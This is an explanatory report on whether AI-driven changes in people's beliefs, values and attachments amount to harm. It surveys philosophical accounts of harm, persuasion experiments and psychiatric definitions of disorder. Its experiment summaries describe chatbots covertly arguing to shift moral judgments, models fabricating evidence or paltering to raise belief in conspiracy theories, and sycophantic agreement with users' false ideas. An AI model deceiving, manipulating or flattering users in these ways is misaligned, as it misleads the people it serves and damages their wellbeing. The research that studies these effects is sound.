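# When AI Changes What People Believe and Want: How to Judge Whether It Is Harm

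## What kinds of change are at issue, and what makes a change a harm?

People talk to artificial intelligence (AI) systems about their work, health, politics and love lives, and these conversations change what some of them believe, what they care about and whom or what they feel close to. The systems include chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, and companion apps, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner, often the same character over months. Some of the changes resemble mental illness, others resemble the influence of a persuasive teacher or a new friend, and a few are merely unusual. Psychiatrists, philosophers, lawmakers and AI developers all have reasons to ask which of these changes are harms, but they do not all define harm the same way.

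### Beliefs, values and attachments

A belief is something a person takes to be true. A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, and it may be brief. A value is a more lasting principle by which a person judges many situations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, relies on this distinction between values and shallow preferences. It gives the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which changes a belief. Or the person might have the facts right but, without noticing the pressure, come to judge that economic needs should override environmental protection, which changes a value. The chatbot might also draft a public comment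 that misstates the person's position, in which case the person's beliefs and values stay the same but their action doesn't reflect them.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second kind of change in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then followed secret instructions to argue for leniency on acts they had rated high and for strictness on acts they had rated low. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later; the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of a few short scenarios can change without a change in values, since someone may judge one manager less harshly and still care about fairness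 as much as ever. But if many such judgments shifted together and the shift lasted, it would be hard to deny that the person's values had changed.

An attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to someone or something and feels distress at its loss. A man who says good night to his AI companion every evening, and grieves when a software update changes its personality, has an attachment to it. He may still know that it is software and hold no false beliefs about it.

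### Five invented cases

The following five people are invented.

- Owen, a surveyor, spends three weeks asking a chatbot about gravity and becomes sure that he has found new physics. The chatbot praises every step. The theory is false. Owen stops sleeping and leaves his job.
- Harold, an electrician, has worked out an equally false theory of gravity with a chatbot's help. He tinkers with it at weekends, goes to work on Mondays and is content.
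- Ingrid used to put duty to her parents and her church first. After eight months of long chats about how to live, she puts her own independence first, and she approves of the change.
- Colin believed for years that NASA staged the moon landings. A chatbot answers his arguments one by one with accurate evidence, and he gives the theory up.
- Tessa has an AI partner on a companion app. She prefers it to dating and says that she is happy.

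Owen and Harold are useful to compare because their beliefs are about equally wrong, but one's life is going worse than the other's. A patient and articulate AI changed Colin's beliefs in much the same way as Owen's, but Colin's became more accurate.

### Three accounts of harm

On the most widely held account, something harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula that a computer could use. In simplified form:

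harm = max(0, W without the influence − W with it)

W stands for how well the person's life goes, on whatever measure one chooses. If the influence leaves the person better off, the subtraction gives a negative number, which the formula replaces with zero, and the gain counts separately as a benefit. If Owen's life would have stood at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 without the chatbot and stands at 2 with it, the harm is max(0, 6 − 2) = 4.

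Setting negative results to zero matters most when there are many people to consider. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But half of those the second drug kills would have lived without it, so it harms one patient in ten, while the first drug harms nobody. Similarly, a chatbot could leave its users' average wellbeing unchanged and still seriously harm some of them, so a trial that finds no average effect does not rule out cases like Owen's.

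The account has well-known problems. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) describes a case in which Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al had not been there. Tim is no worse off than he would have been, so the formula gives a harm of zero, which is hard to believe. Such cases arise easily with consumer software. If this chatbot had not flattered Owen, a rival product might have done so within the week. Richens and colleagues reply that one can hold the second assailant's behaviour fixed and count only the direct effect of Al's action. That gives the expected verdict on Al, but anyone assessing harm must then also decide which indirect effects to leave out.

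Adam Wingårdh raises a newer, more fundamental objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event. Without the chatbot, Owen might have kept his job, or he might have quarrelled with his manager and left anyway. The full version of the formula averages over such possibilities, weighted by their probability, to give an expected harm. If Wingårdh is right, that number summarises the evidence about people like Owen, not a fact about how his own life would have gone.

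A second account compares the person with their own past: they suffer harm if they are worse off than before. This is easier to apply because a person's past leaves records, unlike the life they would otherwise have had. The standard counterexample is a doctor whose drug slows a dying patient's decline. The patient is worse off after taking the drug than before, but the doctor has surely done no harm. Unruh, who defends the before-and-after comparison, replies that the patient does suffer a harm, but the doctor did not inflict it. She concedes that the account fails for someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off.

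The third account makes no comparison. To suffer harm is to be in a bad state, however one got there and whatever the alternative. This covers the person born in pain, and it covers Owen's sleeplessness without requiring speculation about how else his life might have gone. It misses losses that leave someone still well off. The professor in Unruh's paper, for example, takes a drug that lowers her very high IQ by a few points, but she is still very clever afterwards. The account also counts as harm some cases that don't seem to be. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, imagines someone who has lost an arm and receives by magic a new one that aches and often goes numb. The new arm is a bad thing to have, but the person who supplied it has not harmed anyone.

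Unruh's own solution combines the last two accounts: a person suffers harm if their wellbeing is below a threshold under which life is bad, or below its earlier level. She allows, though, that the counterfactual comparison captures intuitions about who or what did the harming. That question is more pressing when the suspected cause is a conversation, so harm here means a change that leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, by some stated measure. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it. Even so, the definition has a modest use as a list of what one has to specify before a claim of harm is definite, and it leaves two items on that list open.

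### The first blank: worse off than what?

The baseline is the situation we compare the changed person to. Tessa's case, which again uses invented numbers, shows how much the judgment of harm depends on the baseline.

| Compared with | W in that situation | W with her AI partner | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| An AI partner that also encourages her to see people | 7 | 6 | 1 |
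| A close human friend | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Nothing about Tessa differs between the rows.

In real data, too, the measured effect depends on the comparison. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companion apps, reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study in the review, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. (The human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have helped them.) *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group chat with the companion app Replika and the other play word games such as Wordle, so it can show how Replika compares with word games but not with a friend. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues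 (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments with 10,101 people in which the control group read information cards that themselves favoured one side. Their results therefore show a persuasive chatbot's effect relative to slanted reading, which may be larger or smaller than its effect relative to leaving people alone.

Beckers and colleagues think that many disputes about harm are really disputes about the baseline, which they call the default. They describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital can agree on every medical fact and still choose different defaults. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human doctor, who would probably have caught the tumour, had read the scan. The hospital replies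 that using the system is the best available policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are fair comparisons.

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to whoever asks, but their examples suggest that it often depends on what one party owes the other. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping golf clubs that she never owed him, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that Bob has already paid for does harm him, because the baseline is then the world in which Bob gets his clubs. By that reasoning, the maker of Tessa's app has not harmed her by failing to supply a human friend. It is less clear whether the maker owes her the better app in the second row, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether it harmed her. Age and culture also complicate the choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far and how fast an AI system may move a user's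 preferences away from a reference path, and acknowledges that the right path depends on cultural and developmental context. A teenager's preferences, for example, would have shifted a good deal in a year even without a chatbot.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross concludes that there is no basic moral fact that an act harmed someone, only facts about how the act compares with particular alternatives. *Some Acts Really Harm*, a reply to him, objects that people trying to avoid harming one another, and courts deciding on damages, need a definite answer. They can get one by stating a baseline, the alternative they compare the act with, but this does not show that they chose the right baseline.

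### The second blank: worse off by what measure?

The formula leaves open what W measures, which could be pleasure, satisfaction, health, the fulfilment of one's wishes or something else. Defenders of the counterfactual account see this openness as a strength. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that this neutrality is an illusion, because people bring unspoken ideas about wellbeing to every case they judge.

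Changes in values make the gap obvious. By the standards Ingrid held before her chats, which put family and church first, her life would have been a 7 without the chatbot and is now a 3, a harm of 4. By her current standards, it would have been a 4 without the chatbot and is now an 8, so the harm is zero. The conversations changed both her life and the standards by which she judges it, and which standards should count is a separate dispute. The same difficulty arises in less reflective cases. In the second week of his discovery, Owen would probably have said in a survey that his life had never been better.

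### Harming and wronging

To wrong people is to treat them in a way that they have a moral claim against. Harm and wrong can each occur without the other. Rabenberg compares a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars by accident with one who loses it to a thief. He thinks the harm is the same in both cases because the loss is the same, but the theft also wrongs the billionaire.

Manipulation can wrong a person without leaving them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers to her. The student benefits, but most people still feel that something was wrong with how it happened. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this "process harm" because manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, which is objectionable whatever the outcome. They reserve "outcome harm"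 for cases in which a person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. This report treats process harm as a wrong and counts only outcome harm as harm. Because it would be unethical to inflict real losses on volunteers, the DeepMind researchers use any change in belief or behaviour relative to the control group as a stand-in for outcome harm. Their experiments therefore detect influence, and showing that the influence is harmful takes further argument.

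Blameless influence can leave someone worse off. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe a person who has good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Colin could be another example. If all his friends come from the moon-landing forum and drop him when he changes his mind, the chatbot may have left him worse off overall, even though it used accurate evidence and fair argument. If it had instead persuaded him with forged documents and his friends had stayed, it would have treated him badly but perhaps not harmed him.

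### Four tests

Four tests offer ways to judge cases like these.

- Disorder: the change is a harm if it amounts to a mental condition that medicine treats as something gone wrong in the person.
- Wellbeing: the change is a harm if the person's life goes worse because of it, whether or not the person feels it.
- Autonomy: the change is suspect if the person no longer acts on beliefs and values that are their own, free of what Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, calls "manipulative or distorting influences".
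- Shared norms: the change is a harm if it breaches standards of belief or conduct on which the person's community agrees.

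## How far do conversations with AI change beliefs and values?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. Researchers ask people their view on a topic, have them chat with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then ask again. A comparison group usually chats about something unrelated. In these experiments, a conversation of five to fifteen minutes moves the average answer by 2 to 25 points on a 100-point scale. The few follow-ups suggest that much of the change fades within months.

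### Moral judgments

In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which a chatbot shifted people's ratings of immoral acts, each participant completed eight rounds, rating a scenario, chatting for five minutes and then rating the scenario again. Four of the chats were about the scenario. The other four were with a different chatbot about neutral topics such as cats and dogs, to measure how much the ratings would change without discussing the scenario.

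The first chatbot secretly argued against each initial rating. To make someone more lenient, it could ask about the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the damage could be undone. To make someone stricter, it could ask about foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role. A good ethics teacher might ask the same questions, but a teacher who always argued the opposite side would usually tell students so.

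After the neutral chats, the average rating stayed at 5.4, immediately and two weeks later. The chatbot had less influence on participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. A small overall shift in its direction had disappeared after two weeks, although punishment ratings ended up about a point higher where it had argued for strictness. If the conversations had changed people's underlying principles, we might expect their views on punishment to follow more closely. Teng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that punishment is a partly separate judgment.

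Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants did not notice the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because a person can like someone and still see that they are arguing for a side. The researchers also do not report asking participants whether they suspected anything.

It is also less certain that the shifts lasted than that they occurred immediately after the chats. Forty-seven participants returned after 14 to 16 days, and their shifts had grown slightly, but by no more than chance would explain. The chatbot had always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a question again. To allow for this, the researchers looked at scenarios from the neutral rounds that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Immediately after the chats,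 only the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had moved. Over the next two weeks, the targeted ratings held steady, but the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the targeted and neutral ratings narrowed.

### Conspiracy theories

Researchers have studied changes of mind like Colin's about the moon landings. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that personalised dialogues with GPT-4 lowered belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether such dialogues could also raise belief in them.

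Researchers recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. An automated fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments classified 91% as false. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes. The model was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

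| Model | Average change when it argued against the theory | Average change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims. Such corrections also worked well on average, and left people in the first two experiments slightly more sceptical than when they started.

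The two directions differed in ways the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the model argued for the theory, that share rose by 9 points at most, which could be due to chance.

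Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect by about two thirds. In 15% of those conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and belief fell. In the rest, it could still mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side, which is called paltering. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also in the fourth experiment, was instructed to promote conspiracy theories but argued against them in 62.5% of cases, and average belief fell by 14 points.

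So the same technique can make a person's beliefs more or less accurate, by about the same amount. A 12-point change could come from a correction or a deception, so its size does not show whether it is harmful. People's own impressions don't help much either. In the first two experiments, people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the other group did, and as no more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because the arguments supported something these people already half believed.

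### Political persuasion

Political trials are larger and give a better idea of what makes a model persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (about 1,500 people) and Poland (about 2,100), the shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian magazine.

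Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. The researchers then varied four things that might make a model more persuasive.

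- Size: multiplying the computing power used in a model's initial training by ten added about 1.6 points.
- Further training: one method used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. It raised the effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.
- Instructions: telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some canvassers do, worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.
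- Personal information: tailoring arguments to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point.

A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This agrees with the result above on tailoring but not with the one on conversation.

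Changes that made models more persuasive in the British study often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but instructing one version of GPT-4o to focus on information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved opinion by an estimated 16 points, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy was apparently a by-product of making so many claims. There are usually plenty of true facts on both sides of a policy question but far fewer in favour of a false conspiracy theory, which would explain why a ban on false claims did weaken the case for the theories in the conspiracy experiments.

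*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. On policy questions, AI moved opinion by about 14 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved it by 8 points after paid preparation and with cash prizes at stake. The fundraisers moved it by 7 points.

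Speed accounted for much of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

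Suspicion of political bias does seem to make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to persuade people of the consensus view among academic economists, and it was less successful when people thought it was politically biased.

Follow-ups show that the political effects fade quickly. After a month, about a third of the effect remained in Lin's experiments, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 British study. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An effect of about 2 points could matter in a close election, but one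 conversation about a policy seems to make little lasting difference to most individuals.

### Stronger and weaker beliefs

Someone can also become more or less sure of a belief without changing sides, and a simple count of changed minds would miss this. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured it in 304 Americans. Participants judged factual claims and matters of opinion on a scale from −50 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to +50 (certainly true, or completely agree). They then read a single AI answer and judged again. The researchers calculated:

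belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

Here *a* is +1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if the AI opposes it. A person who goes from +10 to +35 after a supportive answer has a belief shift of 25 but has not changed sides.

In 21% of cases people changed sides to agree with the AI. In another 38% they moved towards its position without changing sides, mostly because they already agreed with it and became more certain. In about a fifth of cases they moved away from its position, often because they had misread which side the AI was on. Answers with more facts, figures and sources moved beliefs further and led more people to change sides. Answers in a highly confident tone ("undoubtedly") moved beliefs by 13.2 points on average, compared with 10.6 for hesitant ones, but did not lead significantly more people to change sides. Answers in a neutral tone moved beliefs furthest,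 by 15.6 points, and did lead more people to change sides.

The factual answers in this experiment were always correct, so the influence was useful, and participants' accuracy on factual claims rose from 63% to 80%. The same kind of influence could do damage when the AI is wrong. Owen might have thought of his theory of gravity before he opened the chatbot. In that case the chatbot only made him believe it more firmly, but that could lead him to leave his job for the theory instead of keeping it as a hobby.

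### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model which position to argue for. Nobody told Owen's chatbot to persuade him of anything. He supplied the theory and it agreed with him. Models often agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency known as sycophancy. Experiments in which the model argues for an assigned position provide little evidence about what happens when it goes along with the user's own ideas.

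The conversations in these studies were also short, whereas Owen's went on for three weeks and Ingrid's for eight months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations is an open question. The effects might build up, or people might tire of the arguments. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected the people they had misled before they left, so their experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise.

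The participants were mostly paid study volunteers. Many were discussing policies they might never have brought up themselves, and those who chose their own conspiracy theory had to be unsure about it. Committed believers like Colin might react differently. None of the participants in the moral-values experiment reported a history of mental disorder, so we can't learn much from it about the people in clinical reports of delusions linked to chatbots.

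Finally, nearly all the results are answers to survey questions. The experiment that came closest to measuring ordinary behaviour was by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the fundraisers by 7 pence. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. None of the experiments measured whether participants later slept worse, neglected their work or fell out with their families, which we would need to know to say that Owen's chatbot harmed him and Harold's did not.

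## What makes a mental state disordered rather than merely deviant?

Owen and Harold hold equally false theories of gravity, but Owen's family is more likely to call a doctor. If the doctor diagnosed a mental illness, many people would take that as proof that the chatbot had harmed him. The disorder test relies on this inference from illness to harm. It also requires a way to tell illness from deviance, which is a departure from what most people in a society think, want or do. Psychiatrists and philosophers have argued for half a century about how to distinguish the two.

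### The American manual and the vote of 1973

Much of the argument concerns the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses, which has contained a general definition of mental disorder since 1980. *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) compares the six versions of that definition. The current version defines a disorder as a "clinically significant disturbance" in a person's thinking, emotions or behaviour that "reflects a dysfunction" in the processes behind them. Deviance in politics, religion or sex does not count as a disorder, and neither does a person's conflict with society, unless a dysfunction in that person has caused it.

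By this rule, Harold is not ill merely because physicists reject his theory. He would be ill if a dysfunction had produced the theory, but the manual does not explain what a dysfunction is. The psychiatrist Alfonso Troisi, whom Vacca and colleagues cite, calls the definition circular because it treats a disorder as a sign of an underlying dysfunction, while the dysfunction is what makes it a disorder.

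A dispute over homosexuality helped shape the American Psychiatric Association's definition of mental disorder. In 1973 the association voted to remove homosexuality from its diagnostic manual, after what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Illness* (2001) describes as "much internal argument and intensive lobbying from activist groups". Psychiatrists then needed a principle to explain why this diagnosis should go and others should stay. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the 1980 edition, and his colleague Jean Endicott looked at a condition's effects on the person, particularly whether it causes distress or disability. They kept words such as "dysfunction" and "abnormal" out of their criteria because such terms "themselves beg definition".

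The 1980 edition of the DSM described disorders as "typically associated" with distress or disability, and mentioned dysfunction only as something psychiatrists infer. In 1994 the fourth edition made significant distress or impairment a condition of most diagnoses. Some religious conservatives then worried that the manual now counted paedophilia as a disorder only if it upset the person who had it. The fifth edition, in 2013, required dysfunction and said only that distress or disability "usually" goes with it. Under the current wording, a psychiatrist could in principle diagnose a disorder that does not harm the person who has it.

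### A part that fails to do its job

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) sought a definition of disease that a biologist could apply without judging whether a condition is good or bad. He proposed that diseases are "internal states that depress a functional ability below species-typical levels". A body part's function is what it contributes to survival and reproduction. The biologist works out what the part usually contributes in people of the patient's sex and age group, then checks whether the patient's part does this with at least typical efficiency. Boorse adds a clause for injuries that the environment inflicts on everyone, which would otherwise count as normal.

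Much of Boorse's paper explains why simpler tests fail. Being short can make someone's life worse than a minor allergy does, but it is not a disease. Cowpox is a disease even though it could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic. Rarity fails as a test because red hair is rare but healthy, and some artery disease is almost universal. Pain fails because childbirth hurts and early tuberculosis may not. Doctors also treat people who have no disease, for example by prescribing contraceptives. So when Boorse calls a state a disease, he does not mean that it makes the person worse off or that anyone should treat it.

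Boorse left mental illness out of the paper as too controversial, though he thinks any legitimate idea of mental health must closely follow the idea of physical health. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend his claim that facts alone determine who is healthy. One problem is the comparison group, which critics call arbitrary. Suppose most people under twenty came to find it hard to make a decision without a chatbot. This would then be typical of their age group, and Boorse could call it a disease only by blaming the environment.

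Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, agrees that some part must have failed, but he judges failure by what the part evolved to do and adds that the failure must harm the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019), his definition requires that the condition result from a mechanism's inability to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that helps explain why the mechanism evolved, and that it cause harm "as judged by the standards of the person's culture". *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* illustrates the first requirement with two people who cannot read. One has a reading disorder because an internal mechanism has failed, while the other never learned to read and has no disorder.

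"Dysfunction" in this sense means that something in the mind has failed, not that the person is coping badly. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?*, which applies Wakefield's definition to drinking, warns against confusing it with being "dysfunctional at work", since people often fail in a job or a marriage without any disorder. Owen's leaving his job is therefore evidence of harm, but not yet of dysfunction.

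The weak point of Wakefield's account is that it depends on claims about evolutionary history. Everyone agrees that hearts evolved to pump blood, but it is less obvious what the mechanisms of belief evolved to do. They may have evolved only to produce accurate beliefs, or also to keep people hopeful and on good terms with their neighbours. Critics say that Wakefield relies on unproven assumptions about such matters.

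### Must a disorder do harm?

Wakefield uses the 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder to argue that the concept of disorder must include a value judgment about harm. He reports that Spitzer never decided whether a dysfunction causes homosexuality. Spitzer argued instead that, in an age of birth control and overpopulation, people were coming to value sexual relationships more for mutual love and satisfaction than for reproduction. By that standard, he reasoned, being gay is not a disorder, because it need not harm anyone apart from the harm a hostile society inflicts. He called the issue "a value judgment about heterosexuality, rather than a factual dispute about homosexuality". Wakefield thinks this was a brilliant way to settle the matter without answering a hopelessly controversial scientific question. He adds that anyone who accepts Boorse's theory, which excludes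 values, must dismiss Spitzer's reasoning as muddled.

Boorse had accused Spitzer of inconsistency for counting the pain of social disapproval as harm in the case of other unusual sexual interests but not homosexuality. Wakefield accepts that Spitzer was inconsistent but thinks the main argument survives. In a later reply, *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) argues that medicine recognizes many harmless diseases. Wakefield had described a small red spot on his own abdomen, caused by a misdirected blood vessel, as a harmless fault that nobody would seriously call a disorder. Boorse points out that dermatology textbooks list such spots among skin diseases. He also uses the example against Spitzer, arguing that if a red spot is harmful enough to count, so is homosexuality, which he says troubles some people far more. In his view, psychiatrists cannot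 avoid asking whether there is a dysfunction.

Boorse is more convincing about medical usage, because he reports his textbooks accurately. But disease in his sense includes red dots, which makes it a poor guide to harm. Spitzer's argument depends heavily on setting aside what society inflicts, so someone has to decide which of a person's troubles come from the condition and which come from other people's reaction to it. If Tessa's friends mocked her for having an AI partner and she became miserable, her misery alone would not show that the attachment was bad for her.

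### Accounts that need no broken part

*What is in a name?*, a review of fifty years of definitions, separates those that require a dysfunction from those that require distress or disability. The philosopher and clinical psychologist Derek Bolton ties disorder to distress that is "unmanageable or disabling", whatever its cause. This approach is attractive partly because clinicians can ask about distress and see disability, but can only guess at what mental mechanisms evolved to do. Bolton also objects that the DSM locates the dysfunction in the individual and so neglects how people and their surroundings affect each other.

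Some recent models of mental illness support him. In these models, a disorder is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another without a single underlying fault, so there may be no broken part to find. In Owen's case, excitement might keep him awake, tiredness might make him less critical, and the next night's conversation might then excite him more.

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz rejected the idea of mental illness. He held that "disease means bodily disease", and that since the mind is not part of the body, people who speak of mental illness are using a metaphor and confusing "medicine with morals". In his view, the label serves social control by presenting a judgement about someone's conduct as a medical finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his position never gained wide acceptance. Boorse quotes the philosopher Lawrie Reznek's reply that Szasz is free to define "disease"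 as he likes, but then shows only that mental illnesses are not "szasziseases". Szasz's worry about control does not depend on his definition, however, since Harold's family might call him ill simply because they are tired of hearing about gravity.

The philosopher Justin Garson holds that at least some forms of madness are "strategies for solving problems, coping with aspects of the environment" or keeping one's mental life in order. For instance, believing they have made a great discovery might protect someone from a sense of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such explanations are easy to invent, and that Garson would have to retreat if neuroscientists found the defective mechanisms they are looking for. Even if he is right, a strategy can do more harm than good. Owen's certainty, for example, might protect his pride but still lose him his income.

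### Three hard cases

**Mania without distress.** Mania is a state of very high mood and energy, often with little sleep and grand plans, and some people enjoy it. Boorse's definition can still count it as a disorder, because mood regulation can fall below the typical level whether or not the person minds. Wakefield's definition requires harm by the standards of the person's culture, so a cheerful patient can also qualify. *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder* describes a later version of his view, in which a dysfunction counts as harmful if it typically causes harm in standard circumstances. On this version, a tumour that surgeons remove early is a disorder even if the patient never feels it, and mania could be one for the same reason.

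Bolton's account has more trouble with mania, because it covers a manic person who can no longer work but not one who feels wonderful and copes well. Some philosophers would extend it to people at raised risk of distress or disability, but being at risk of an illness is different from having one. Szasz would not call mania an illness unless someone found a bodily disease behind it, and Garson would first ask whether it served a purpose.

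**Normal grief.** A widow may be unable to work or sleep for weeks after her husband dies. Boorse and Wakefield can both say that nothing in her has failed, because grief is a normal response to such a loss. The DSM excludes an "expectable or culturally approved response to a common stressor or loss" from its definition of disorder. She would count as ill under Bolton's wording alone, since her distress is disabling. The psychologist Raymond Bergner avoids this by defining disorder as disability or suffering that is not "situationally expectable". But this definition requires a judgment about what is normal, which the appeal to distress seemed to avoid. That judgment is harder for new kinds of loss. Nobody has much experience of how long a man should grieve when a software update changes his AI companion's personality, and it is debatable whether his loss is a "common" one.

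*The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry* argues, against Wakefield, that sound mental processes can produce what looks like dysfunction in surroundings very unlike those in which they evolved. Garson has also suggested that some conditions psychiatrists call disorders are mismatches between a person's traits and their situation. A chatbot that is fluent, tireless and always admiring could well create such an environment. Throughout human history, a knowledgeable person who patiently agreed with every step of an argument was probably worth listening to.

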